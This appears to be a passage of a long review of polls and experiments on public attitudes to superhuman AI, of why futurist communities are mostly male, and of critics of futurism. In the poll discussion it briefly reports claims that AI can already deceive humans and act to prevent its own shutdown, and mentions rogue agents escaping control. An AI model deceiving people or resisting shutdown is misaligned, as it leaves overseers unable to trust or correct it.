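In the 2025 poll, 67 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed, while 23 percent thought either technical limits or the government would prevent it. Someone who expects a government ban may still think engineers could otherwise succeed, so the poll didn't quite measure whether people think superhuman AI is possible. Very few people said it would never arrive.

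Fear was about as common as expectation. About 66 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and the same share said this about AI becoming impossible to control. Another 23 percent called extinction a bad reason, though some of them may have misread the "not" in the question, and others may have thought extinction too far-fetched to count. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults saw at least a 61 percent chance of "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards. These people might still feel safe with good safeguards.

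Many of the same people also saw good reasons to build superhuman AI. Two-thirds thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason, and 58 percent thought the same of ending disease, ageing and death, a central aim of transhumanism. For expert-level AI, which would only match skilled humans, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to build it. Perhaps many people want cures but have doubts about immortality, although the two questions were about different kinds of AI.

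The pollsters then asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said never, and another 34 percent said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The second group would accept superintelligence on that condition, so the combined 64 percent of Americans are not all opponents of it. Only 16 percent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

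The polls from autumn 2026 used different questions, so they can't show a trend. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another Bryson Gillette survey, of 1,000 registered voters in late September. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 58 percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it.

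The polling firm Data for Progress got a higher figure when it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. The bill would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, so people who wanted only the pause had to give one answer to both proposals. The bill also defines superintelligent programs partly by their ability to resist being shut down. Few people would want a machine like that, whatever they thought of a highly intelligent one that followed instructions.

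Many people who don't want a ban on AI development would still like to slow it down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet only 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent preferred to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which is a safeguard for AI already operating in the world rather than confined to a box.

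Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes wisdom, and people may be more sceptical about that part. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, describes an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens in which three-quarters thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions. If respondents meant future machines too, many Americans may expect AI to outdo every scientist but doubt that it could ever be wise, which is fairly close to the popular picture of a brain that only calculates.

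### Who is for it and who is against it

Men and women had almost the same expectations in the 2025 poll: 68 percent of men and 66 percent of women thought that superhuman AI would be developed. They differed much more about whether they wanted it. Men were 66 percent of the people who favoured building it under current conditions. If half the sample was male, this works out as

0.16 × 0.66 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 21 percent of men,

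compared with about 11 percent of women. Supporters were also fairly young, with 39 percent of them under 35, and 22 percent worked in technology.

In the Bryson Gillette poll, 70 percent of people aged 55 and over expected superhuman AI, compared with 64 percent of younger adults. The older group also made up 45 percent of those who wanted it banned or delayed until it was safe. Expectations varied little by party, from 65 percent of Democrats to 71 percent of independents. Republicans made up 47 percent of the supporters. Opponents had similar levels of education to the public as a whole. Bryson Gillette gives no breakdown by religion, so the poll can't show whether religious people's dislike of uploading extends to superintelligence.

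If Cave's explanation is right, affluent white men should fear superintelligence most. The difference between men and women goes against this, and so does the income pattern in a broader survey. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average about AI's negative effects.

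That survey covered AI in general, as did Blue Rose Research (2026), whose web panels included 6,594 Americans in March. Blue Rose found that 48 percent of men and 40 percent of women were optimistic about AI's future. Black respondents were more optimistic than white respondents, and people under 35 were more optimistic than those over 65. The age gap may not last, since Gallup found that attitudes to AI became less positive in 2026, most sharply among young adults.

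A quiz in the 2025 poll gives Cave more support. The pollsters asked people which of 16 things AI could already do, then sorted respondents by score. The highest scorers were the most afraid. They also tended to have higher incomes, 72 percent were white, and slightly more than half were men.

| Answer about superhuman AI | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be developed | 77% | 66% | 54% |
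| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Nobody should build it, or not until it is proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Companies should build it normally or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |

People who scored higher on the pollsters' questions about AI were more afraid of it. But the pollsters counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so someone who already believed alarming things about AI would score higher. That would produce some of this pattern even if knowledge had no effect. Low scorers may also have been less sure of all their answers.

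By contrast, 46 percent of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 52 percent of people who worked in AI. This support might reflect the pride that Kelly describes, but people also tend to think well of the industry that employs them.

### Fear of machines and fear of people

The brain-in-a-box image shows a machine acting on its own, which worries many people but isn't their main worry. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing it. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* likewise describes easily feeling afraid of a bad actor who used AI and drones to police the public, but not of an AI that had escaped human control.

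Many people also worry about the second danger. Most Americans in the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Around the same time, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. These polls came soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the fear may fade. The phrase "rogue agents" fits one part of the image, because the agents act against their makers' wishes, but it suggests many programs at work on the internet.

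Ordinary worries about AI were common well before those warnings. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In November 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited. That share reached 52 percent in summer 2023 and was 52 percent again in June 2026, when only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In the June 2026 survey, 71 percent expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

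Those worries could easily affect answers about superintelligence. Someone who expects to lose their job to a chatbot has good reason to oppose a smarter one, whether or not they picture a disembodied brain. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers.

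People can also worry about AI without thinking about it very much. In the five-country survey of June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Only 31 percent were confident that it would benefit humanity. When asked about particular effects, 60 percent were concerned about relationships and 57 percent about jobs. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, while left- or right-wing views made no clear difference. Neither result is about superintelligence, so it is hard to know how far the American findings apply elsewhere.

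### Do stories about extinction change people's minds?

Polls can't show whether a particular story about AI causes fear, because frightened people may seek out frightening stories. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiments, three online studies run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

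Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

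The headlines about extinction modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe. In the first study, ratings rose by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 percent of the scale's range. In the third study, they rose by a similar 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale in the same study, the rise was only 0.31 points, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few could have looked true by chance without this correction.

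Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a common complaint against people who warn about superintelligence. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance, but the larger third study found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. They gave similar ratings for how bad each would be, which is strange if they took extinction literally.

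The experiments also count against the simplest version of Schmitt's complaint about glowing brains, that one worry pushes out another in a reader's mind. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, points out that funders and regulators could still neglect present harms even if individual readers don't. The headline studies also can't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the forecast, because no group read about the same catastrophe caused by a different kind of AI.

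In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a rationalist blogger welcomed Hoes's result but was furious that she had announced it on social media with the words "sci-fi doom". Her experiments had contradicted one criticism of people who warn about extinction, but her announcement still made their concern sound like fiction.

A story can also raise concern without making anyone act. The Seismic Foundation tested this on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans and 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

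Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds placed them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They suggest that extinction messages did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of a machine takeover.

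The test shows which messages won, but not whether those explanations are right. It also forces a ranking, so the theme in last place might still persuade many people. Three messages are very few to judge a theme by. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one odd message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, and one or two weak messages could have hurt the extinction theme similarly. The test was run almost a year before the warnings of autumn 2026, and people may respond differently now.

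Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* help people to imagine losing control of AI but leave them feeling that it belongs with superhero villains. If so, an image could make a danger both easier to picture and harder to take seriously. They contrast these films with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. Its viewers had learned about Hiroshima at school, and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has lived through anything like a superintelligence.

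### Pictures of AI

Researchers have studied the words in AI coverage far more than the pictures, as Lock notes in *The robot or the brain?* Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested the effects of both in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a nationally representative American survey. Participants read about AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box. They saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture, and then said whether they supported developing, funding or banning AI.

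The text affected support for AI more than the pictures did. People who read about social progress supported AI more than people who read about Pandora's box. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text they accompanied. On this evidence, a scary picture above a newspaper article probably does little unless the article gives it a meaning.

The experiment nearly compares a machine without a body to one with a body, because an assistant like Siri is only a voice. But differences in familiarity could hide the effect of a body, since many people use a virtual assistant every day and few own a personal robot. The menacing AIs were also the only group chosen to be frightening. None of the pictures showed a floating brain, and participants judged AI in general.

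Years of watching films may matter more than a few minutes with a single picture. For a thesis on AI, Obozintsev analysed media coverage and ran a framing experiment. People's written answers suggested that threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment gave them a foundation for understanding AI. But in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found that, among members of a national panel, science-fiction viewing was linked to changes in support for AI only under some conditions. The link between science fiction and approval was more consistent in the uploading studies.

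Believing that a machine can have a mind may make people more open to it. In one experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), researchers used videos to persuade some participants that robots could have a conscious mind. Those participants expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots, and were more interested in having one as a companion. They also saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive, but no greater a threat to safety or jobs. These robots were humanlike and had friendly roles, so people might respond very differently to a conscious superintelligence in a sealed room.

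### The metaphors people choose

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked people for their own image of AI instead of showing them one. In most months between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans and asked each to complete the sentence "AI is like…". After removing answers that ChatGPT seemed to have written, they had 11,790 metaphors, which they sorted into 20 main types with the help of a computer program.

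The brain was the second most common comparison for AI, with 1,187 answers, or 10 percent, just behind tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives. Search engines came next with 9 percent, then assistants and robots with 8 percent each. Only 1 percent compared AI to a god. So the brain is a familiar way to think about AI, but about nine in ten people chose something else.

Their brain was also much friendlier than the one in the basement. One person described "an external brain you can access to help you solve problems". Another described a human brain without distractions or emotions, which is colder and a little closer to the image. None of the 20 types closely resembled the global brain. The nearest were a few comparisons to jungles and ecosystems, one of which mentioned an "interconnected network of pathways". This fits the idea that people find one mind easier to imagine than a network,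 but most had probably only encountered AI as a single chatbot.

People who called AI a brain trusted it more and were more willing to use it, even when the researchers compared them with people of similar age, race, sex and experience of AI. All the metaphors together accounted for only an additional 3 percentage points of the variation in trust and 2 points of the variation in willingness to use AI. Thinking of AI as a brain might make someone trust it, or someone who already trusts it might choose a flattering comparison. Everyone wrote their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so having just written "brain" could have affected their answers.

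Women and non-binary people more often chose robots and genies, while men more often chose teachers, search engines and computers. Non-white participants chose genies and gods more often than white participants did. They also trusted AI more, so the image of an all-powerful being evidently doesn't frighten everyone.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 80 people, 20 per group, to see an AI system described by a metaphor that was either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent. Their interest in trying the system averaged 3.35 for the warm and competent metaphor, 2.55 for the cold and competent one, and under 1.7 for both incompetent ones. The brain in a box is competent and cold, so warmth might make it considerably more appealing.

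But groups of 20 are small, and answers in the cold and competent group varied a lot. The statistics also seem to contain an error. The paper gives a p-value of 0.021 for the extra benefit of combining warmth with competence, but the F statistic beside it, 1.54, would give a p-value of about 0.22, so the combination may add nothing beyond the separate effects of warmth and competence. People were also deciding whether to try a product, which they could stop using if they didn't like it.

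### A direct test of the image

None of these experiments compares an isolated superintelligence with a networked or embodied one. To do that, researchers could randomly divide 4,000 adults from a representative panel into five groups of 800. Four groups would read about a superintelligence with the same abilities, the same makers and the same chance of causing harm. In the first version, it would be a single mind on a computer in a sealed room. The second would put that mind in a robot body but keep it in the room. In the third, it would have no body but would work with people over the internet every day. The fourth would replace the single mind with a network of people and machines. Each version after the first changes one main feature of an earlier one, so the researchers could tell whether people were reacting to the body, the isolation or the single mind. Everyone would then rate separately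 how possible the superintelligence was, how much they feared it, how much they wanted it and how sensible they found a person who predicted it. Comparing two groups of this size would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, since

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 800.

The fifth group would read only a definition of superintelligence, describe what they pictured, and then answer the same questions. Their descriptions would show how many people think of a brain in a box unprompted.

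## Why are futurist communities mostly male, and is the image responsible?

In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, men made up about two-thirds of the Americans who favoured building superhuman AI under current conditions. In surveys of transhumanists and rationalists, men usually make up about nine-tenths of respondents. Superhuman AI is one of these communities' main hopes, but the communities are much more male than its supporters among the public, so a difference of opinion between men and women probably isn't the whole explanation.

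### Counting the members

The first list of speakers for the 2009 Singularity Summit included no women. After some criticism, the final programme had one woman among 25 speakers. Treder (2009), in *Women, Men, Logic, and Emotion*, also gave figures for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank he helped run. Men were 71 percent of its nearly one thousand Facebook followers, and women held four of its 15 fellowships.

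Surveys of transhumanists found even fewer women. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a hostile account of the World Transhumanist Association's third member survey, reports that 90 percent of respondents were male. Pellissier (2012), who wanted the movement to broaden its appeal, gives a figure of 90.1 percent for a survey by Terasem, another transhumanist organisation. That survey was clearly meant for enthusiasts, since it asked people for their main reason for wanting immortality. H+ Magazine reports that only 53.6 percent of the Terasem respondents would choose to be male if they could return in another body after death.

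The share of women among rationalists has changed little. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, 8.4 percent of 1,090 respondents were female. The figure rose to 16.2 percent in 2016, when the organisers deliberately included people who had moved to related sites. In the 2024 survey, which only 279 people answered, 8.4 percent gave their sex at birth as female, and about 12 percent were women by gender, which includes trans women. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* gives a similar figure, 12.1 percent female, for readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. That survey is much larger, with 5,975 participants according to *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025).

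Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, overlaps with AI-safety circles. It is less male than the other communities. Men made up 76 percent of respondents to its community survey in 2014 and 69 percent in 2024, when women made up 26 percent.

All these surveys are voluntary, and men may be keener to fill in long questionnaires about themselves. *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022* found that applicants to effective altruism's main conferences were more diverse than the people who completed its survey. But the imbalance doesn't come only from the questionnaires. The rationalist who compared the blog's readers with the American public thought 80% or 90% men sounded about right for the meetups he had seen.

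### Treder's argument about emotion

Treder accepted that girls are as capable as boys in maths and science, and looked for a difference in their interests. Fewer than 20 percent of American engineering graduates were women. In a survey of high-school students, four times as many boys as girls called computer science a "very good" career choice. He also cited a Canadian study in which women were better than men at recognising emotions in faces. Autism can make this harder, and it affects more men than women. Treder added that Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis on the autism spectrum, was fairly common among high achievers in some fields, where precise attention to detail is an advantage.

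He suggested that these differences might help explain why men outnumber women in engineering, computing and futurism. He also worried that some transhumanist leaders might be bad at understanding emotions, and wrote that he would "certainly not relish" a post-Singularity world designed by such men.

His readers were not persuaded. One thought the Canadian study showed only a stereotype produced by culture, and that experience could override most inborn differences between male and female brains. This reader also thought transhumanist leaders had trouble understanding power, including how race, class and sex had shaped their own groups. Another suggested that women might avoid computing because it changes so fast that anyone who takes a few years off to raise children falls behind. A third doubted that society lets women be the emotional ones. She had seen men throw tantrums at work without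 consequences, while she got into serious trouble for showing slight displeasure.

The point about careers is the most damaging because it could explain Treder's figures for computing without any difference in emotional understanding. He also had no measurements of transhumanist leaders. Even if some of them struggle to read faces, they could still care a great deal about how others feel.

### Recruitment from computing and science fiction

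Futurist groups may be mostly male because they recruit from groups that already are. *State of JavaScript*, an annual survey of programmers, had 39,471 respondents in 2022, and *A look at gender demographics in the developer community* reports that only 7 percent of them identified as women, non-binary or gender-non-conforming. A club that recruited only from these programmers would have a smaller share of women than LessWrong does, even if its ideas put nobody off.

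But many futurists don't work in computing. In the Terasem survey, 37.9 percent of respondents were in maths, science or computers. Suppose that none of those people were women, and that the other 62.1 percent were half women. The share of women would then be

0.621 × 0.5 ≈ 31 percent,

whereas the real figure was below 10 percent. The same calculation for LessWrong in 2024, when about 58 percent of respondents worked or studied in computing, gives 21 percent, against the actual 12 percent. Some of the others worked in finance, engineering or physics, which also have more men, so recruitment by occupation may explain more than this. It still seems unlikely to explain everything.

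Recruitment through friends could explain some of the rest. A commenter on Astrogator's Logs' *I Coulda Been a Messiah!* suggested that transhumanism began with well-off white men in California, who mostly knew people like themselves, and that the group stayed much the same because members brought in their friends. How people arrive does seem to matter. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, 33 percent of women and 17 percent of men had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, while men were more likely to have come from other blogs. Fewer than a hundred women answered, so these percentages are rough.

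Science fiction fandom is another likely source of members, since its fans approve more of mind uploading. Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, surveyed 6,840 people, mostly members of three fan groups, including furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with five statements, which supported cloning to extend life, gene therapy against ageing, uploading one's mind before death, nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, and using technology to evolve humankind.

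| Group | People | Men | Men's average score | Everyone else's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Wars* fans | 236 | 55% | 5.00 | 4.48 |
| Furries | 1,507 | 61% | 4.52 | 4.47 |
| Anime fans | 4,770 | 75% | 4.24 | 3.74 |
| University students | 327 | 20% | 3.32 | 2.78 |

None of the fan groups was as male as the respondents to the transhumanist surveys. The fans were volunteers from conventions and online communities, and they can't represent every kind of science-fiction fan. But they show that a group can be full of people who like transhumanist ideas without being 90 percent male.

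### The vision of the future

In mathbabe's *I am a futurist* (2015), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes looking into futurism and finding white North American men between 55 and 65 who talked about living longer and uploading their brains. She called it "not a particularly appealing pool", mainly because futurists ignored social problems, but decided to become a futurist anyway. She objected partly to the men and partly to what they talked about, and it's hard to tell which mattered more.

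In *Maybe women should design our sci-fi future*, a woman writing in The Elysian objects more clearly to the vision. She dislikes science fiction because its characters wear uniform jumpsuits, eat microwave meals and live between metal walls, and she thinks technologists are now building the future that boys who love spaceships wanted. This is close to the complaint that the brain in a box has a bleak and solitary life, although she doesn't mention superintelligence.

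MEL Magazine calls worry about a robot takeover "a distinctly male pastime". It quotes Lydia Nicholas, a researcher at the British charity Nesta, who thinks men learn to see their thoughts as logical, while women learn to see theirs as emotional and tied to the body. A perfectly rational machine might therefore seem more plausible to men. Susan Cox-Smith of the research lab Changeist argues that men can find the singularity exciting because they have never had much power taken from them, and so assume their lives will go on as before. The science-fiction writer Madeline Ashby, quoted in AAI Foresight's *Signals*, similarly links optimistic futures to people "who have not had to struggle".

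Nicholas's explanation doesn't fit the 2025 poll very well, because women were almost as likely as men to expect superhuman AI. Cox-Smith's explanation fits better, because women were much less likely to want it. Neither explains why so few of the women who worry about AI join groups that share their worry.

The results from Brooks and colleagues suggest that differences in taste are real but fairly small. Men scored about half a point higher than everyone else in three of the four groups. The gap was statistically significant only among anime fans, but it was just as large among *Star Wars* fans and students, whose samples were much smaller. Fan group membership accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in scores as gender did. *Star Wars* fans who weren't men were keener on transhumanism than male anime fans or male students.

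Half a point is about a third of a standard deviation. A small difference in averages can become a larger one among the keenest people, who are the most likely to join a group. Suppose that enthusiasm follows a bell curve for both men and women, and that people join only if they are at least three standard deviations above the women's average. About 0.38 percent of men and 0.135 percent of women would join, so the group would be

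0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.135) ≈ 74 percent male.

Reaching 90 percent with the same cutoff would take a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, more than twice what the survey found. The survey also had no statement about AI, so the gap over superintelligence could be bigger.

Other groups that think about the future have more women. *Life Extension Values Clarification Survey Results at 30-April-2008* (2008) lists 1,814 men and 716 women, so 28 percent of the respondents were women. The World Transhumanist Association's survey from that time was 90 percent male. The wish for a longer life therefore doesn't seem to keep most women away, though about a third of the respondents definitely believed in God, and many probably weren't transhumanists. Women make up a larger share of professional futurists, who help companies and governments plan. According to futurethink's *Why Greater Diversity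 is Crucial to Futurism Field*, 194 (38 percent) of the Association of Professional Futurists' 510 members were women. Futures Digest's *Women’s Legacy in Futures Studies* found that women made up almost 45 percent of its board in November 2025. These futurists seldom need to discuss superintelligence, but they also belong to a paid profession, which may attract women for other reasons.

Women are about as scarce on LessWrong as in the transhumanist organisations, even though LessWrong's members have argued about the brain-in-a-box image for years, while many transhumanists care more about ageing. If the image put women off, LessWrong should be more male. The comparison is crude because the surveys differ in date and wording, but it gives no sign that the image itself has an effect.

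### The people already there

Some women say the members themselves put them off. One woman wrote in Futurism's *Calling all women futurists* that she loves thinking about technology, but that the dominance of white men made her feel "a bit like this isn't a space or movement I belong in". The shortage of women was itself a reason for her to stay away, so an imbalance can persist after its original cause has gone.

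The biologist Athena Andreadis, who writes Astrogator's Logs, had been involved with the IEET and left. A friend told her that transhumanism was a white boys' club because "primarily white boys think about this stuff". She replied that she had thought about genetic engineering, prostheses and longevity ever since she became a biologist. What she saw as bad science and something like a cult drove her away. A commenter called AnneC, who didn't object to the subject either, gave a related reason. She found leading transhumanists far too easily impressed, because they generously praised anyone who used the right buzzwords and seemed to agree with them.

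Bakker and Bos collected explanations from about 60 people, roughly 40 of them women, at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam in November 2022. Participants mentioned men who dominated discussions, flirting in professional settings and a sense of competing to be the best reasoner. They also blamed recruitment from science and engineering courses. A few suggested giving more attention to causes other than AI, and this suggestion comes closest to blaming the image of superintelligence. The ideas came from a short brainstorming session, and some participants had known about the movement for only a few weeks.

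Attendance records are a better test. *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* examined who came to effective altruism events in London from 2016 to 2018. Women were as likely as men to attend once but less likely to return, and only eight women went to seven or more events, compared with 33 men. Women were about as likely as men to attend most talks and reading groups but much less likely to attend socials and strategy meetings. The socials included Disney princess film marathons, so too much talk about computers doesn't obviously explain the difference.

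These records are some evidence against the recruitment explanation, because the group attracted women and then lost them. One of Bakker and Bos's readers defended the explanation by pointing out that the women who came might have studied different subjects from the men. If people without a technical background are less likely to return, whatever their sex, the kinds of people the group recruited could still explain the pattern. The records would need to include each person's subject to settle this. They also come from a movement in which AI is one cause among several, so they may not apply to a singularity conference.

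### A taste for risk

Men take more risks than women on average, and Brooks and colleagues suggest that this may make them more open to transhumanism. It could help explain why men are more willing to build superintelligence or to imagine replacing their own brains. But it is a poor explanation for why LessWrong is mostly male, because many members want to prevent a catastrophe, and AI safety should appeal to women if they are more cautious.

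Joining an odd group also carries a social risk, since friends and employers may laugh. Perhaps men mind this less. But a commenter on Astrogator's Logs said that many cults have fairly even numbers of men and women, so strange beliefs don't always produce a male group. Brooks and colleagues didn't measure risk-taking, and a study of it would need to separate physical danger from embarrassment.

### The people who aren't there

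Membership figures can't show how many people a group has put off. If 900 men and 100 women hear about a group and all of them join, the group is 10 percent female. Another group that reaches 900 men and 900 women ends up with the same percentage if all the men join but 800 of the women dislike what they hear and stay away.

Researchers could ask people who left what changed their minds, and people who never joined whether they had heard of the group. Researchers in London interviewed women about their attendance, and the women mostly talked about a lack of time. They said drawbacks specific to women weren't a major factor, though some had experienced sexual harassment or felt uncomfortable with anti-feminist views. The researchers had yet to interview women who had stopped coming, who might have given very different answers. At EA Global in 2022, women and non-binary people rated how welcome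 they felt at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for men, but these ratings exclude anyone who felt too unwelcome to attend.

To find out whether the brain-in-a-box image matters, researchers would have to ask people what they pictured when they first heard about a group before asking why they stayed away, because the second question might influence the answer to the first. They should include men who stayed away as well as women, because an image that repels both sexes equally can't explain why most members are male. Comparing women and men in the same occupation would also help, since a female programmer who has heard of LessWrong and ignored it is better evidence about the image than a woman who has never come across it.

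## How has the image affected the reputation of futurist communities?

Outsiders have joked about futurists since at least the 1990s, and some critics now call them dangerous. The hostility could come from the brain-in-a-box image, from the wider forecast of superintelligence, or from futurists' wealth, politics and behaviour. The early jokes were mostly about the forecast, while later critics write mostly about money and power and rarely mention the image.

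### Raptures and apocalypses

According to SF Encyclopedia, a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Christians believe that at the Rapture God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The joke compares two promises of escape from death, and it would work just as well if the superintelligence were a network or had a body. It doesn't imply that the forecast is wrong, since the singularity does happen in the novel.

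The phrase "the rapture of the nerds" soon became better known than its source. The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012) is an online discussion with the two novelists about their book *The Rapture of the Nerds*. One reader remembered seeing the phrase before and guessed that it came from one of Stross's earlier novels, and another pointed to MacLeod.

Stross distanced himself from futurists in an essay quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, a post by Robin Hanson. He complains that readers of his novel *Accelerando* take him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot", and he objects to the forecast of a singularity by telling them that "Santa Claus doesn't exist". He also objects to the politics of many people who believed the forecast, calling economic libertarianism a drastic over-simplification of human behaviour that could lead to "post-industrial feudalism". The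 two objections are separate, because someone could expect a singularity without being a libertarian, or the reverse.

Press coverage in 2010 was fairly friendly. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, which describes that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco, is amused but respectful: "Yesterday's tech-obsessed fantasist is today's credible expert." The article uses "nerdocalypse" for the bad outcome of a singularity, not for the people who expect one, although the headline asks whether futurists are leading everyone towards it. Even Stewart Brand, one of the visionaries it profiles, thought "the Rapture of the Nerds" correctly described the singularity.

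The article included several images of superintelligence. Ben Goertzel spoke of a being so much cleverer than people that nobody could predict what would follow. The biophysicist Gregory Stock described a "planetary superorganism" made of people and their technology, which is much closer to the global brain. The roboticist David Hanson thought people feared intelligent machines because they didn't see them as friends, and he was building lovable ones.

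Two of the people in the article rejected the name "singularitarian". Max More thought the idea of the singularity relied too much on a single method of forecasting. Demis Hassabis, who went on to lead Google DeepMind, found the idea "a bit Californian" and thought AI was still far from being dangerous. But he shared much of the singularitarians' ambition, since he was already trying to build AI with general intelligence.

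Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, paid more attention to how the Singularity Institute's members talked, describing "intense anxiety mixed with excited anticipation" in their discussions. When somebody proposed an alarming new scenario, a member would reply, "Oh, now I'm really beginning to worry." Readers might find this habit odd whatever they thought of the forecast.

Other writers compared the forecast to a religion. The Scientific American interviewer who was astonished by Yudkowsky's beliefs compared him to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Collins also ran the US National Institutes of Health, so the comparison hardly shows that someone with one surprising belief is a poor judge of everything else. Dale Carrico, an academic critic of futurism, calls its most ambitious form "faith-based" and pseudo-scientific. Carrico means the comparison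 as an accusation, unlike Geraci, who uses religion to explain why the forecast appeals to people. He also complains that people who treat technological progress as destiny overlook the political struggles over who benefits from it.

### Cegłowski's talk

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked both the image and the people who believed in it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of his talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 about Bostrom's book of the same name. He breaks Bostrom's argument into six premises: thinking minds exist, the brain is made of ordinary matter, many other kinds of mind are possible, computers can still become much faster, an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself whatever its goals were.

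Cegłowski then tells a story about researchers who build a robot to be funny. Over a weekend it rewrites itself repeatedly, and on Monday the researchers die laughing at its first joke. He admits this is a caricature and says he wants to "vaccinate" his audience against Bostrom's argument. The story keeps the small team and sudden rise of the brain-in-a-box image but makes both ridiculous.

He offers two ways to judge a strange idea. Suppose people in robes knock on a door and announce that a UFO is coming in two years. On the "inside view", the householder asks the visitors for their evidence and considers it. On the "outside view", he or she notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult, however good their answers are.

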